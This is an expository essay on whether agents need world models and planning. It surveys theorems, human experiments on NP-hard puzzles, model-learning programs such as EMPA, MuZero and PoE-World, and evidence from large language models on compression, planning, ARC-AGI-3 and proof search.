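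In the theorem, the agent also has to press a button before it has pushed the door even once, a constraint that Brooks's robots could often avoid. If the agent could try the door first, it could estimate the probability on the spot and wouldn't need to have learned it. An agent can use the world in place of a model only when it can look or try before committing itself, and Richens and colleagues mention animals that can't practise because a failed attempt might kill them.

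It is also doubtful whether any imperfect agent does well at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent's policy is suboptimal and depends only on the current state, no fixed δ below 1 holds for goals of every depth. Because errors accumulate, an agent that reaches each subgoal 99% as often as possible has only 37% of the best possible success rate after 100 subgoals, and less than 1% after 500.

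This is a smaller problem than it seems, because Richens and colleagues' proof uses only about n goals for each transition. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. Lu and colleagues also prove a local version, in which an agent that does well at goals about one transition must have an accurate model of that transition. For P = ½, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.037. But their test needs the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of a world the tester already knows.

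Cifuentes (2026) removes other assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. He extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below ½, and shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act randomly. For example, the agent can be given a choice between opening the door on its next push and failing to open it on several pushes in a row. If an optimal agent prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures, the probability that a push opens the door must be between 0.276 and 0.318.

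His theorem also covers agents that see only part of the state, or even none of it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive, but it holds because the goals refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without noticing. After its first choice, it can move at random until it reaches the right state. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to be quick.

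The recovered model can miss rare events. If an action causes a disaster once in 1,000 times, the error bound for n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability of the disaster, so the agent may behave as if the disaster never happens. The model also need not represent what causes what. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can reach its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. It would need to know this to cope with changes in the world itself.

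### Whether they need to plan

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that the model is compact. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning.

No real agent could store such a table. If an agent makes ten attempts, each of which can succeed or fail, there are 1,024 possible sequences of results. Any set of these sequences can define a goal, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different goals. An agent that can handle any of them has to work out its actions from something much smaller than a table, such as a model or a set of general rules.

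In some worlds, such rules can't replace planning. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems from 3-SAT formulas. A very small circuit can predict the effect of every action, but choosing the best action is NP-complete. Unless NP problems have small circuits, training can't produce a policy of practical size that picks the right action in every state without extra computation. An agent with a model of the world can search for a good action instead, though it may need an NP solver to do so quickly.

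In other tasks, by contrast, a good rule for acting is much shorter than a model of the environment. A thermostat keeps a house warm with the rule "turn on the heating below 20 degrees", although a model of how heat moves through the house could fill many pages. Planning is necessary when no short rule picks good actions, which is more likely when there is a wide range of goals. A planner with a model of the house could also work out how to dry the laundry or keep one room cool, while the thermostat would need a new rule for each.

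## Experiments on people and on programs that learn a model and plan

People learn and plan without a fast NP solver. Psychologists have measured how well people solve small instances of NP-hard puzzles and what makes some instances harder than others. Engineers have built programs that learn a model and plan with it, and compared some of them with people on the same games.

### People on NP-hard puzzles

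In the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such puzzles with 10 or 12 items each. Participants had two four-minute attempts at each puzzle, and they earned more the closer they came to the highest possible value. They found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, but the average set they submitted was worth 97.4% of the best one, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random.

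The participants tried about 14 sets per attempt, while a puzzle had 1,381 full knapsacks on average. Fourteen random tries would have found the best set only about 10% of the time, so the participants weren't searching at random. They tended to start with the items that had the highest value for their weight, then looked for improvements. They rarely took out items they had put in early, so a bad start often led to a bad result.

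Computer scientists call this starting method the greedy algorithm. Suppose a knapsack holds up to 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $7 each. The greedy algorithm takes the $9 item and has no room for another, although the other two are worth $14 together. A method by Sartaj Sahni tries every set of k items as a start and fills the rest of the knapsack greedily. Here k = 1 is enough, because after starting with one $7 item, the method adds the other. With 12 items, there are 12 possible starts for k = 1, 66 for k = 2 and 220 for k = 3.

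Murawski and Bossaerts found that fewer people solved the puzzles that required a higher k. *Not so smart?* (2023) used the same eight puzzles to study "smart" drugs and found the same pattern. Its participants solved 50.3% of the puzzles. The drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

People often didn't know that they had succeeded. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second. They had no sign that they could stop, because finding a good set doesn't prove that there isn't a better one.

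On the puzzles where the fewest people found the best set, the average value of the sets people chose was closest to the maximum. These puzzles may have had many nearly perfect sets, which would make the best one hard to find and a good one easy. People can therefore miss the best set and still do well at the task that matters to them. But all these puzzles were tiny for a computer, which can check all 4,096 subsets of 12 items in a fraction of a second, and the experiment can't show how people would do with hundreds of items. With only eight puzzles, Murawski and Bossaerts also couldn't separate the effect of k from that of other features, such as how closely the values followed the weights.

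### Which instances people find hard

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) looked for measures of difficulty that apply to more than one NP problem. They recruited 24 people for a 3-SAT task and 23 for a task about routes, and added data from an earlier knapsack experiment. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so a guess would be right half the time. In the 3-SAT task, each clause was a light bulb with three switches, and participants had to say whether all the bulbs could be on at once.

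| Task | Questions per person | Size of each question | Time limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 64 | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Route through all cities within a given length | 72 | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack with a given minimum value | 72 | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

One measure was how tightly the conditions restrict the answer. A 3-SAT clause rules out one assignment in eight. Five variables have 32 assignments, so a random formula with 10 clauses has 32 × (7/8)¹⁰, or about 8.4, solutions on average. With 24 clauses the average is 1.3, and with 35 it is 0.3. A solution is usually easy to find with 10 clauses, and a contradiction is usually easy to spot with 35. With 24, about half of all formulas have a solution, and telling which ones do is hardest. Computers are also slowest near this point, which for large formulas is about 4.27 clauses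 per variable.

People also did worst on questions whose conditions were neither very loose nor very tight. Compared with questions that had much looser or much tighter conditions, their odds of answering correctly were about one-fifth as high in 3-SAT, one-eighth as high for routes and one-quarter as high for knapsacks. A fall from 95% to 70% correct, for example, cuts the odds to about one-eighth. Participants also spent about 16 seconds longer on 3-SAT formulas of this kind and five seconds longer on such routes.

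Another measure was the distance between the target and the best possible value. If the shortest route is 900 km, it is easy to see that some route is shorter than 1,500 km, but hard to tell whether one is shorter than 910 km. This distance explained 74% of the differences in accuracy between route questions and 47% between knapsack questions, but only 17% in 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the distance is zero for every formula with a solution, and people did worse on those formulas, so Franco and colleagues couldn't tell whether the distance mattered or only the existence of a solution.

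People also seem to rule out many possibilities at once. In 3-SAT, for instance, a person who spots a few clauses that can't all be true can reject the whole formula. When the answer to a question was "no", people searched for less time if the target was far out of reach. If they had tried combinations one by one, they would have needed about the same effort for every such question, because they would have had to try every combination to find that none worked.

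All three problems are NP-complete, so worst-case theory gives no reason to expect one of these questions to be harder than another. But the features of the instance predicted difficulty for both people and computers. Franco and colleagues drew their instances at random, though, and nobody knows whether everyday tasks resemble those instances.

### Planning in a world that repeats itself

According to the tractable cognition thesis, people can plan in everyday situations because some feature of those situations makes planning easy. One candidate is repetition. Floors of an office building look alike, and so do many streets. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people store such places as short programs, like "one room, copied four times, with two copies turned around". They could then plan a search of one room and reuse the plan in the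 others.

Reusing one plan in identical rooms could save a lot of planning. Someone who has to look in 20 places can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. If the places form four identical rooms of five, the searcher only has to compare 120 orders for one room and can use the same order in all four. The resulting route may be longer than the best one, because it is sometimes quicker to leave a room half searched and come back later.

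Kryven and colleagues had 30 people search for hidden exits in mazes made of repeated parts, and analysed 20 mazes. In their computer model of the participants, the language model GPT-4 writes Python programs that rebuild a maze from its parts. The computer model gives more weight to programs that are short and reproduce the maze well. It then finds the best way to search each kind of part and always goes to the nearest part next. Kryven and colleagues compared this model with a planner that finds the best route through the whole maze and with one that gives less weight to distant rewards. They designed the mazes so that neither planner would usually search part by part.

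Most people searched part by part, and the new model predicted their choices better than either planner. However, people could also search this way by following a simple rule, "finish this room, then go to the nearest one", without any program in their heads. The experiment therefore shows that people search as the theory predicts, but not how they store the map. If people search this way to save effort, those who reflect less might do it more. Pilot experiments found that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking did search this way more, but the correlation wasn't significant in the main experiment. Kryven and colleagues think their strict definition of searching part by part may have hidden it.

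The participants also saw the walls from the start and knew what they were looking for, so they had little to learn about how the mazes worked.

### Learning a new game in minutes

In a new video game, a player has to find out how things behave before planning. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) describe a program called EMPA that learns this about as quickly as people do, in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, such as one where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. All objects were plain coloured blocks, so a player couldn't recognise a key or a spider by its looks.

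EMPA describes a game with rules about how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA doesn't have to try them one by one because it can learn most rules separately. For example, the effect of the player touching a spider is independent of the effect of a box touching a hole. EMPA considers only 14 types of effect, and it can usually identify which one applies to a pair of kinds from a single collision.

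One of the games is based on *Zelda*. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spiders. EMPA learns it as follows:

1. It watches for 15 steps without moving. At first it predicts that the spiders move at random, but soon it finds rules that predict their movements better.
2. It doesn't know what happens when the player touches anything, so it adopts the goal of touching one object of each kind.
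3. It simulates possible moves with its current rules and follows the first path it finds to one of these objects.
4. After several dozen steps, its rules say that walls block the player and that spiders are deadly. It now plans paths to the key and the door that avoid the spiders.
5. After a few hundred steps, it has learned that the player can pick up the key. Holding a key might change what other objects do, so EMPA plans to touch them again.
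6. About a hundred steps later, it has found only one difference, which is that touching the door with the key wins the level. It therefore makes this effect conditional on having the key.

In the next level the layout is different, but EMPA immediately plans a path to the key and then to the door. EMPA may also plan a path to a bat or a scorpion the first time one appears, to see what happens. Throughout the game, it compares each prediction with what it observes and makes a new plan if the player is in the wrong place or a dangerous object nearby has moved unexpectedly.

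Tsividis and colleagues measured learning by multiplying the share of levels a player won by the number of levels won per step. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times as much as one who wins two of five levels in 250,000 steps. EMPA's score was between one-tenth and ten times the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and EMPA scored higher than people on roughly two-thirds of the games.

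They also tested DDQN, a model-free neural network. It scored more than 100 times lower than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times lower on 22. People and EMPA won the *Zelda* game in under 500 steps, while DDQN needed 100,000 steps to win the first four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

This comparison counts steps in the game, not computing time. EMPA could compute for up to 24 hours per game, with the game paused while it did. DDQN also had to learn from raw images and had no prior knowledge of objects. Tsividis and colleagues say they didn't intend DDQN as a serious rival. The gap measures the combined value of EMPA's prior knowledge, model, exploration and planning.

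To separate these, the researchers removed parts of the program, EMPA. Without its exploration goals, EMPA pursued only the ways of winning that it already knew and sometimes acted at random. It failed at many games in which the player must do several things in order before earning any reward. With five possible actions, random choices produce a particular sequence of ten actions, on average, only once in about ten million tries.

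EMPA's planner mattered too. Tsividis and colleagues tested versions without the intermediate goals, the preference for moving closer to useful objects, or the rule for discarding states that contain nothing new, which comes from Lipovetzky and Geffner's search method. With any one of these missing, EMPA couldn't win a single level of some games, and it did worse still with several missing. The weakened versions failed about as often as DDQN. But Tsividis and colleagues didn't test a version without the learned model, so their study doesn't show how much the model contributes on its own.

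### Programs that start with less knowledge

Hutter's agent AIXI needs no rules about objects, but no computer can run it. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, a simplified version that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces AIXI's programs with context trees, which predict the next bit of data from at most the last D bits. For example, one tree predicts a 1 after "11" and a 0 after anything else. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of up to five, and more than 200 billion with a depth of up to six. MC-AIXI-CTW averages the predictions of all trees up to depth D, giving more weight to small trees. Because the trees share most of their parts, it updates only D + 1 places in memory for each new bit.

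The program plans by simulating many random futures and spending most of its time on those that look promising, instead of going through AIXI's whole tree of actions and percepts. It learned to play a simple form of poker, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a version of *Pac-Man* in which the player sees only part of the maze. In *Pac-Man* it learned to find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a pill that makes them harmless.

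The experiment showed that one program can learn small tasks of different kinds from only bits and rewards. But context trees are a poor way to describe most worlds. They can't use anything that happened more than D bits ago. They may also have to learn that ghosts are dangerous again for each pattern of bits in which a ghost appears, while a person who learns this once knows it everywhere in the maze.

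MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, uses neural networks instead. It learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, although nobody programmed into its model how a move changes the board or the screen. For each sequence of moves that the program considers, the model predicts only the reward, how well the game is likely to go from there and which moves look good next, not what the screen will look like. An agent can therefore plan with a model that leaves out most of the data. MuZero can ignore the background scenery, which the smallest program that reproduces a recording of the game has to include. But MuZero learned slowly. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play.

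Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much MuZero gains from planning. In Go, it played much better when it planned for 50 seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second. In Atari games, more planning helped only up to a point, and a trained MuZero played well even when it picked its moves without looking ahead. This difference fits the argument that planning is necessary only where no short rule picks good actions. Many Atari games seem to have a short rule that works, and MuZero had learned it with the help of planning.

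*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested MuZero in more detail by removing and changing parts of it, using Atari games, simulated movement tasks and Go on a small board. Planning helped most during training, because it gave the network better moves to imitate and led the program to more useful situations. Shallow planning was usually enough, except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. Planning alone didn't make MuZero good at handling unfamiliar situations, where its model may be wrong.

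Planning takes time that a program could spend on gaining experience. In an hour, a program gets 3,600 moves to learn from if it plans for one second before each move, but only 60 if it plans for a minute. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) studied this trade-off and found that programs needed both planning and a network that generalises from past situations, and that they did best with a moderate amount of planning per move.

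A better model can make learning much faster. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, an improved MuZero that beat the typical human score on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. One change trained the model to predict the network's own description of the next frame as well as the rewards. Removing this change lowered scores more than removing either of the other two main changes. This is better evidence for the value of a learned model than the comparison between EMPA and DDQN, because the two versions of EfficientZero started with the same input and knowledge. EfficientZero also shows that a neural network doesn't need rules about objects to learn quickly, at least in Atari games.

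### World models written as code

Language models have made it easier to learn models in the form of programs. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis published in 2024, a language model writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each action. WorldCoder runs the program on recorded observations, and the language model revises it where the predictions are wrong. This is a search for a program that fits the data, in which the language model suggests the candidates.

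WorldCoder also favors programs in which some plan reaches the reward. It could therefore select a false program, such as one in which switching off the lights in a paperclip factory doubles its output, but it then tries the plan and rules out the program if the plan fails. This method works better in simple games, where a failed plan wastes only a few moves, than in a real factory.

According to *PoE-World* (2025), systems like WorldCoder learn from little data but struggle beyond simple grid worlds because they must find one large program that describes the whole environment. Instead, PoE-World has a language model write many small programs and combines their predictions by multiplying probabilities.

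For example, one program might give a 90% chance that the player moves right when someone presses the right arrow key. Another might give a 99% chance that the player stays put when there is a wall to the right. When both conditions hold, multiplying the two programs' probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for staying. The combined chance of staying is 0.099 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 92%. Neither program refers to the other, so one that predicts badly can be replaced without changing the rest.

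The models that PoE-World built from a brief demonstration supported planning in complex Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare and random actions achieve almost nothing. But the demonstration supplied some of the exploration that EMPA had to do without one. PoE-World also focuses on finding the model and doesn't address the computational problem of planning with it, so it is evidence about only the induction part of the claim that induction and planning are enough.

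In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested model learning and planning together on board and card games. They gave a language model the rules in plain English and some recorded games, and had it write a program that lists the legal moves and computes what each one does. A conventional search method then used this program to plan. In nine of ten games, this combination did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly. The result suggests that a language model can describe a game correctly and still play it badly without a separate planner. But the system was given the rules, so it had much less to discover than a player who starts with only the board.

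### Solving puzzles by compression

CompressARC, a program that Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in 2025, tests induction without any actions. It solves puzzles from ARC, a collection that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow.

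CompressARC is a small neural network with about 76,000 adjustable numbers. Other networks train on large collections of text or puzzles, but CompressARC starts each puzzle with random settings and learns only from that puzzle. It tries to make the following total as small as possible:

bits needed to describe the network's input + bits needed to correct its output

The input starts out as random noise. Storing information about the particular puzzle in the input takes bits, and so does correcting each square the network gets wrong. The network also outputs the missing grid, and since there is nothing to compare that grid with, whatever the network produces there is its answer. If filling enclosed areas with yellow helps reproduce the known grids with few bits, the network will probably fill them in the missing grid too.

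The program took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the puzzles in the evaluation set, far fewer than today's large language models. It could fill in areas and connect dots, but it failed at counting and at rules that repeat an operation many times. So compression can find the right rule from a handful of examples without earlier training, although it usually didn't here. Gradually adjusting the network doesn't guarantee finding the shortest description, and a description that is short for this network may not match the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind.

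Liao and Gu also built a lot of knowledge about the puzzles into the network. For example, it initially treats all colours the same, and it treats rotated and mirrored grids alike. A network without these features would have to learn from two or three examples that red and blue play similar roles.

### What the designers supply

Every program described here received help of this kind, which may have solved the hardest part of the problem. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. It knows from the start which object is the player and which are walls, and it assumes that a game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. Its rules also come from the language the games were written in. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work as well in a world that doesn't match its assumptions so closely.

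EMPA's prior gives equal weight to all possible games, so it doesn't favor short descriptions. The descriptions are short because EMPA's language has ready-made words for pushing, destroying and picking up. Specifying one of the 3.6 × 10³⁷ games takes only about 125 bits. In a language without these words, the same game might take thousands of bits, far too many for a blind search.

A model may have no short form in a language that lacks the right constructs. *Synthesis of Procedural Models for Deterministic Transition Systems* (Segovia-Aguas, Ferrer-Mestres and Jiménez, 2023) gives the example of a stack of pancakes. A cook can put a spatula anywhere in the stack and flip everything above it. In the planning language STRIPS, a general action can change only a fixed number of facts, but a flip can move any number of pancakes. A short program with a loop describes flips in stacks of any height.

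Segovia-Aguas and colleagues search for models among programs with loops and conditions, without using a language model. They keep the search manageable by allowing only loops that go through the list of objects and then stop. Someone still has to provide that list and say which properties of each object matter.

In *Relevance Based Planning* (2009), Baum proposed a planning method based on how he himself solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The method starts with a rough plan that may pass through obstacles, such as a box in the way. It then simulates the plan step by step and, at each obstacle, searches for a way to remove it. The search ignores boxes that never get in the way. However, for every new kind of task, the method needs procedures that recognise obstacles, remove them and detect when the puzzle has become unsolvable. Baum expected that programs would have to learn the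 more complicated procedures from examples. He worked through examples from Sokoban but reported no experiments comparing the method with other planners.

In the newer systems, much of this knowledge comes from a language model. Nobody has to write down what a ladder or a key does, because the language model was trained on text about them. This makes the systems more general but their results harder to interpret. *Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984, so a language model's training data probably include descriptions of it. When PoE-World builds a good model of the game from a brief demonstration, some of that model may come from those descriptions. To reduce this problem, Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games for the experiment.

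## What large AI models show

Large language models write programs, make plans and prove theorems, and engineers built them without an NP solver. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and change the weights little by little so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This is a kind of model induction, although the engineers don't search for the smallest model.

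### Why predicting text compresses it

A good predictor can shorten a text by giving likely symbols short codes. Suppose a language has only two symbols, A and B, and A appears three-quarters of the time. A sender and a receiver who share a predictor can use arithmetic coding, which assigns each message a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. If the predictor always gives A a 75% chance, messages that begin with A get the stretch from 0 to 0.75. Those that begin with AB get the last quarter of that stretch, from 0.5625 to 0.75. Every binary number that begins with 0.101 lies in this last quarter, so the three bits 101 are enough to send AB.

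A message with probability p takes at most log₂(1/p) + 2 bits. Since p is the product of the probabilities of the symbols, each symbol adds log₂(1/its probability). Here an A adds 0.415 bits and a B adds 2 bits, or 0.811 bits per symbol on average. Now suppose the text also follows a rule. An A always comes after a B, and after an A the next symbol is B one time in three. Three-quarters of the symbols are still A, but a predictor that knows the rule does better:

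| Prediction | Bits per symbol | Bits for a million symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% A | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Always 90% A | 0.944 | 944,000 |
| Always 75% A | 0.811 | 811,000 |
| Follows the rule | 0.689 | 689,000 |

Language models learn by reducing the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log(1/p) is also the ideal code length for that token, so better prediction of the training text means a shorter code for it.

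Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, derives this training objective from the search for the simplest explanation. To send data from a source D, one can first describe a model μ and then encode the data with its help. The expected length is about

K(μ) + H(D) + KL(D‖μ)

where K(μ) is the length of the model's description, H(D) is the randomness that no model can remove, and KL(D‖μ) is the number of bits wasted because μ differs from D. Once engineers have chosen the number of weights, K(μ) is more or less fixed, and training reduces the waste.

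Fortnow also proves a limit, using a cryptographic generator that stretches a random key into a long string. Even the best polynomial-time model of the generator's outputs gives every string nearly the same probability. If the key has 128 bits and the output has a million, someone who knows the key can describe the output in little more than 128 bits, while the model needs about a million. Fortnow sees an advantage in handling complexity this way, because a model that can't compute a pattern can still give sensible probabilities.

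### Compression and ability

In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, as a general compressor. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, but it compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. Chinchilla's figures don't include the size of the model itself.

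A year later, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress new text on the same subjects. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The correlation with average scores was about −0.95, so compression accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in those scores.

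Other work found exceptions. Hong Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can predict their training text equally well and still differ in how well they learn other tasks. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how scores on individual tasks change as models get better at prediction, and found that the scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

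One reason may be that a large difference in ability can produce only a tiny difference in compression. Suppose a mathematical solution has 1,000 tokens and only one contains the decisive idea. A model that learns to predict that token might save five bits, or 0.005 bits per token, while another model might save more by predicting punctuation better. Developers also train models further with rewards for correct answers, which can improve their mathematics without improving their predictions of ordinary text. The correlation is strong across a broad mix of models and tasks, but bits per character are a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task.

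### Whether a huge network is a compact model

Delétang and colleagues pointed out that Chinchilla is a bad compressor if its size counts. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and one of their data sets was a single gigabyte of Wikipedia. But language models learn from far more text. Suppose a network of this size learns from 10 trillion tokens of four characters each, or 40 terabytes, and can then encode that text at 2.4 bits per token. The encoded text takes up 3 terabytes, and including the weights adds less than 5%.

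The sender doesn't have to send the weights. Sender and receiver can start with the same untrained network and training program. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on it in the same way. Early batches take more bits because the network still predicts badly. If the average over the whole run is 2.5 bits per token, the total is 3.1 terabytes plus a short program, however many weights the network has. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in 2018 that this method compresses data much better than several ways of encoding a trained network's weights directly.

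The dispute is about whether this makes the network a compact model in Baum's sense. The short program can produce the network only from the training text. The network's weights take up 1.1 trillion bits, about 14,000 times Baum's estimate for human DNA. At an error rate of 5%, the Occam bound for a model that long requires about 16 trillion independent examples, more than the training text contains. The network is much shorter than its training data, but its length alone can't explain why it works on new text.

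Achille and Soatto doubt that a small model is the right aim, because a fact that was useless during training may save a long search on a later problem. On their theory, if a short program generated all human text, the benefit of more data would level off once a model had learned that program. They connect the steady gains from larger training sets with Hilberg's law, a conjecture that the information shared by two texts of n tokens grows like n^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is ½, texts 100 times as long share ten times as much information. But people have seen these gains only with the amounts of data tried so far, so the gains could level off with more data.

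### Planning and NP-complete problems

Early language models were poor planners. In tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 solved only about a third of small block-stacking problems. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan on their own. Later that year the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the block-stacking problems, but only 52.8% when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names.

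In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave models tasks from a recent planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planner. When they disguised the names in the tasks, all the language models did worse, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. By 2026, models could also plan by writing a planning program. GPT-6 Astra did this for Drexler and colleagues, with better results than conventional planners except in the harder domains.

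Fortnow explains why writing down intermediate steps helps. The largest networks have only about a hundred layers, so they can't carry out a long computation in a single pass. But working out a computer's next state from its current one takes very few layers, so a model can write down the state of a computation, read it back and write down the next. It can also write a program and run it. With enough steps, a model can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm this way, including those that search for a plan.

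Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested whether models choose the right algorithm. They paired each of twelve NP-complete problems with a similar problem in P. For example, colouring a map with three colours is NP-complete, but colouring it with two is easy. A program can colour one country red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, until the map is finished or two neighbours have the same colour. Each of twelve models had one attempt at writing a Python program for each of 2,114 problem statements, and the program had to pass every test.

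On average, the twelve models solved 63.8% of the statements in P and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% and 68.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra was not included.

This gap shows that correct programs for NP-complete problems are harder to write. It should not be attributed to the exponential time that these problems may require, because the test cases were small enough for the researchers' own programs to solve. Giving the models' programs ten seconds instead of one raised the score on NP-complete statements only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Of the test cases that failed on these statements, 44.1% ended in a crash, 33.2% in a wrong answer and 22.7% in a timeout. Nearly half of all crashes came from broken or incomplete code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long correct programs for NP-complete problems have to run.

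Sayeedi and colleagues also had another AI system reword the problems until a panel of four models failed. The solutions stayed the same, but the problems no longer looked like textbook exercises.

| Problems | Original wording | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| In P | 86.0% | 56.4% |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% |

Rewording lowered scores more on the easy problems, so the gap between easy and hard problems shrank from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Scores on the P version of satisfiability, in which each clause has two variables instead of three, fell from 94.0% to 45.4%. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a familiar problem instead of working out its structure. That is plausible, but they selected the new wordings for being difficult and didn't measure how much worse people would do on them. Annotators checked 480 of the reworded statements and removed 20 that had changed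 the task or introduced an error, so some of the unchecked ones are probably faulty too.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests what a system can do without textbook problems to draw on. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the objects are or how to win. The player has to:

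- explore, by trying actions that reveal how the game works;
- build a model that predicts what each action does;
- infer the goal;
- plan actions that reach it.

The original claim covers only modelling and planning. The games resemble those that EMPA learned, but the system gets no list of objects.

The score also depends on efficiency, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the points for a level. People can solve all the games. At release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

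A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each screen and carries out the model's moves. The Standard harness works the same way for models from every company. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its own company's features for managing context, which is the text the model can consider at once. OpenAI designed the features that GPT-6 Astra used.

These features matter because the games produce a lot of data. If each square takes one token, a screen takes 4,096 tokens, and about 244 screens fill a context of a million tokens. A model that has lost its early observations can't use them to test a theory about the game, however good it is at finding theories. A program that saves the right notes solves that problem without making the model better at induction.

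GPT-6 Astra got both scores on the same day, so the gap between them is not progress over time. The gap shows that GPT-6 Astra could learn and plan well enough to play these games almost perfectly with suitable support. It doesn't show how other models would do with equally good support, so the Standard score is the fairer comparison between companies. If all levels counted equally, a player who finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 62.7%, so that score doesn't mean the model failed at 37.3% of the games. The foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence.

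The model played without an NP solver, but neither score shows how it played. It may build an explicit model of each game and search through it, or it may have learned general habits of exploration from other games.

### Searching for proofs

Proof search is closer to what an NP solver would do. Gödel asked whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is an NP question if the proof is in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean is such a language, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

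In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

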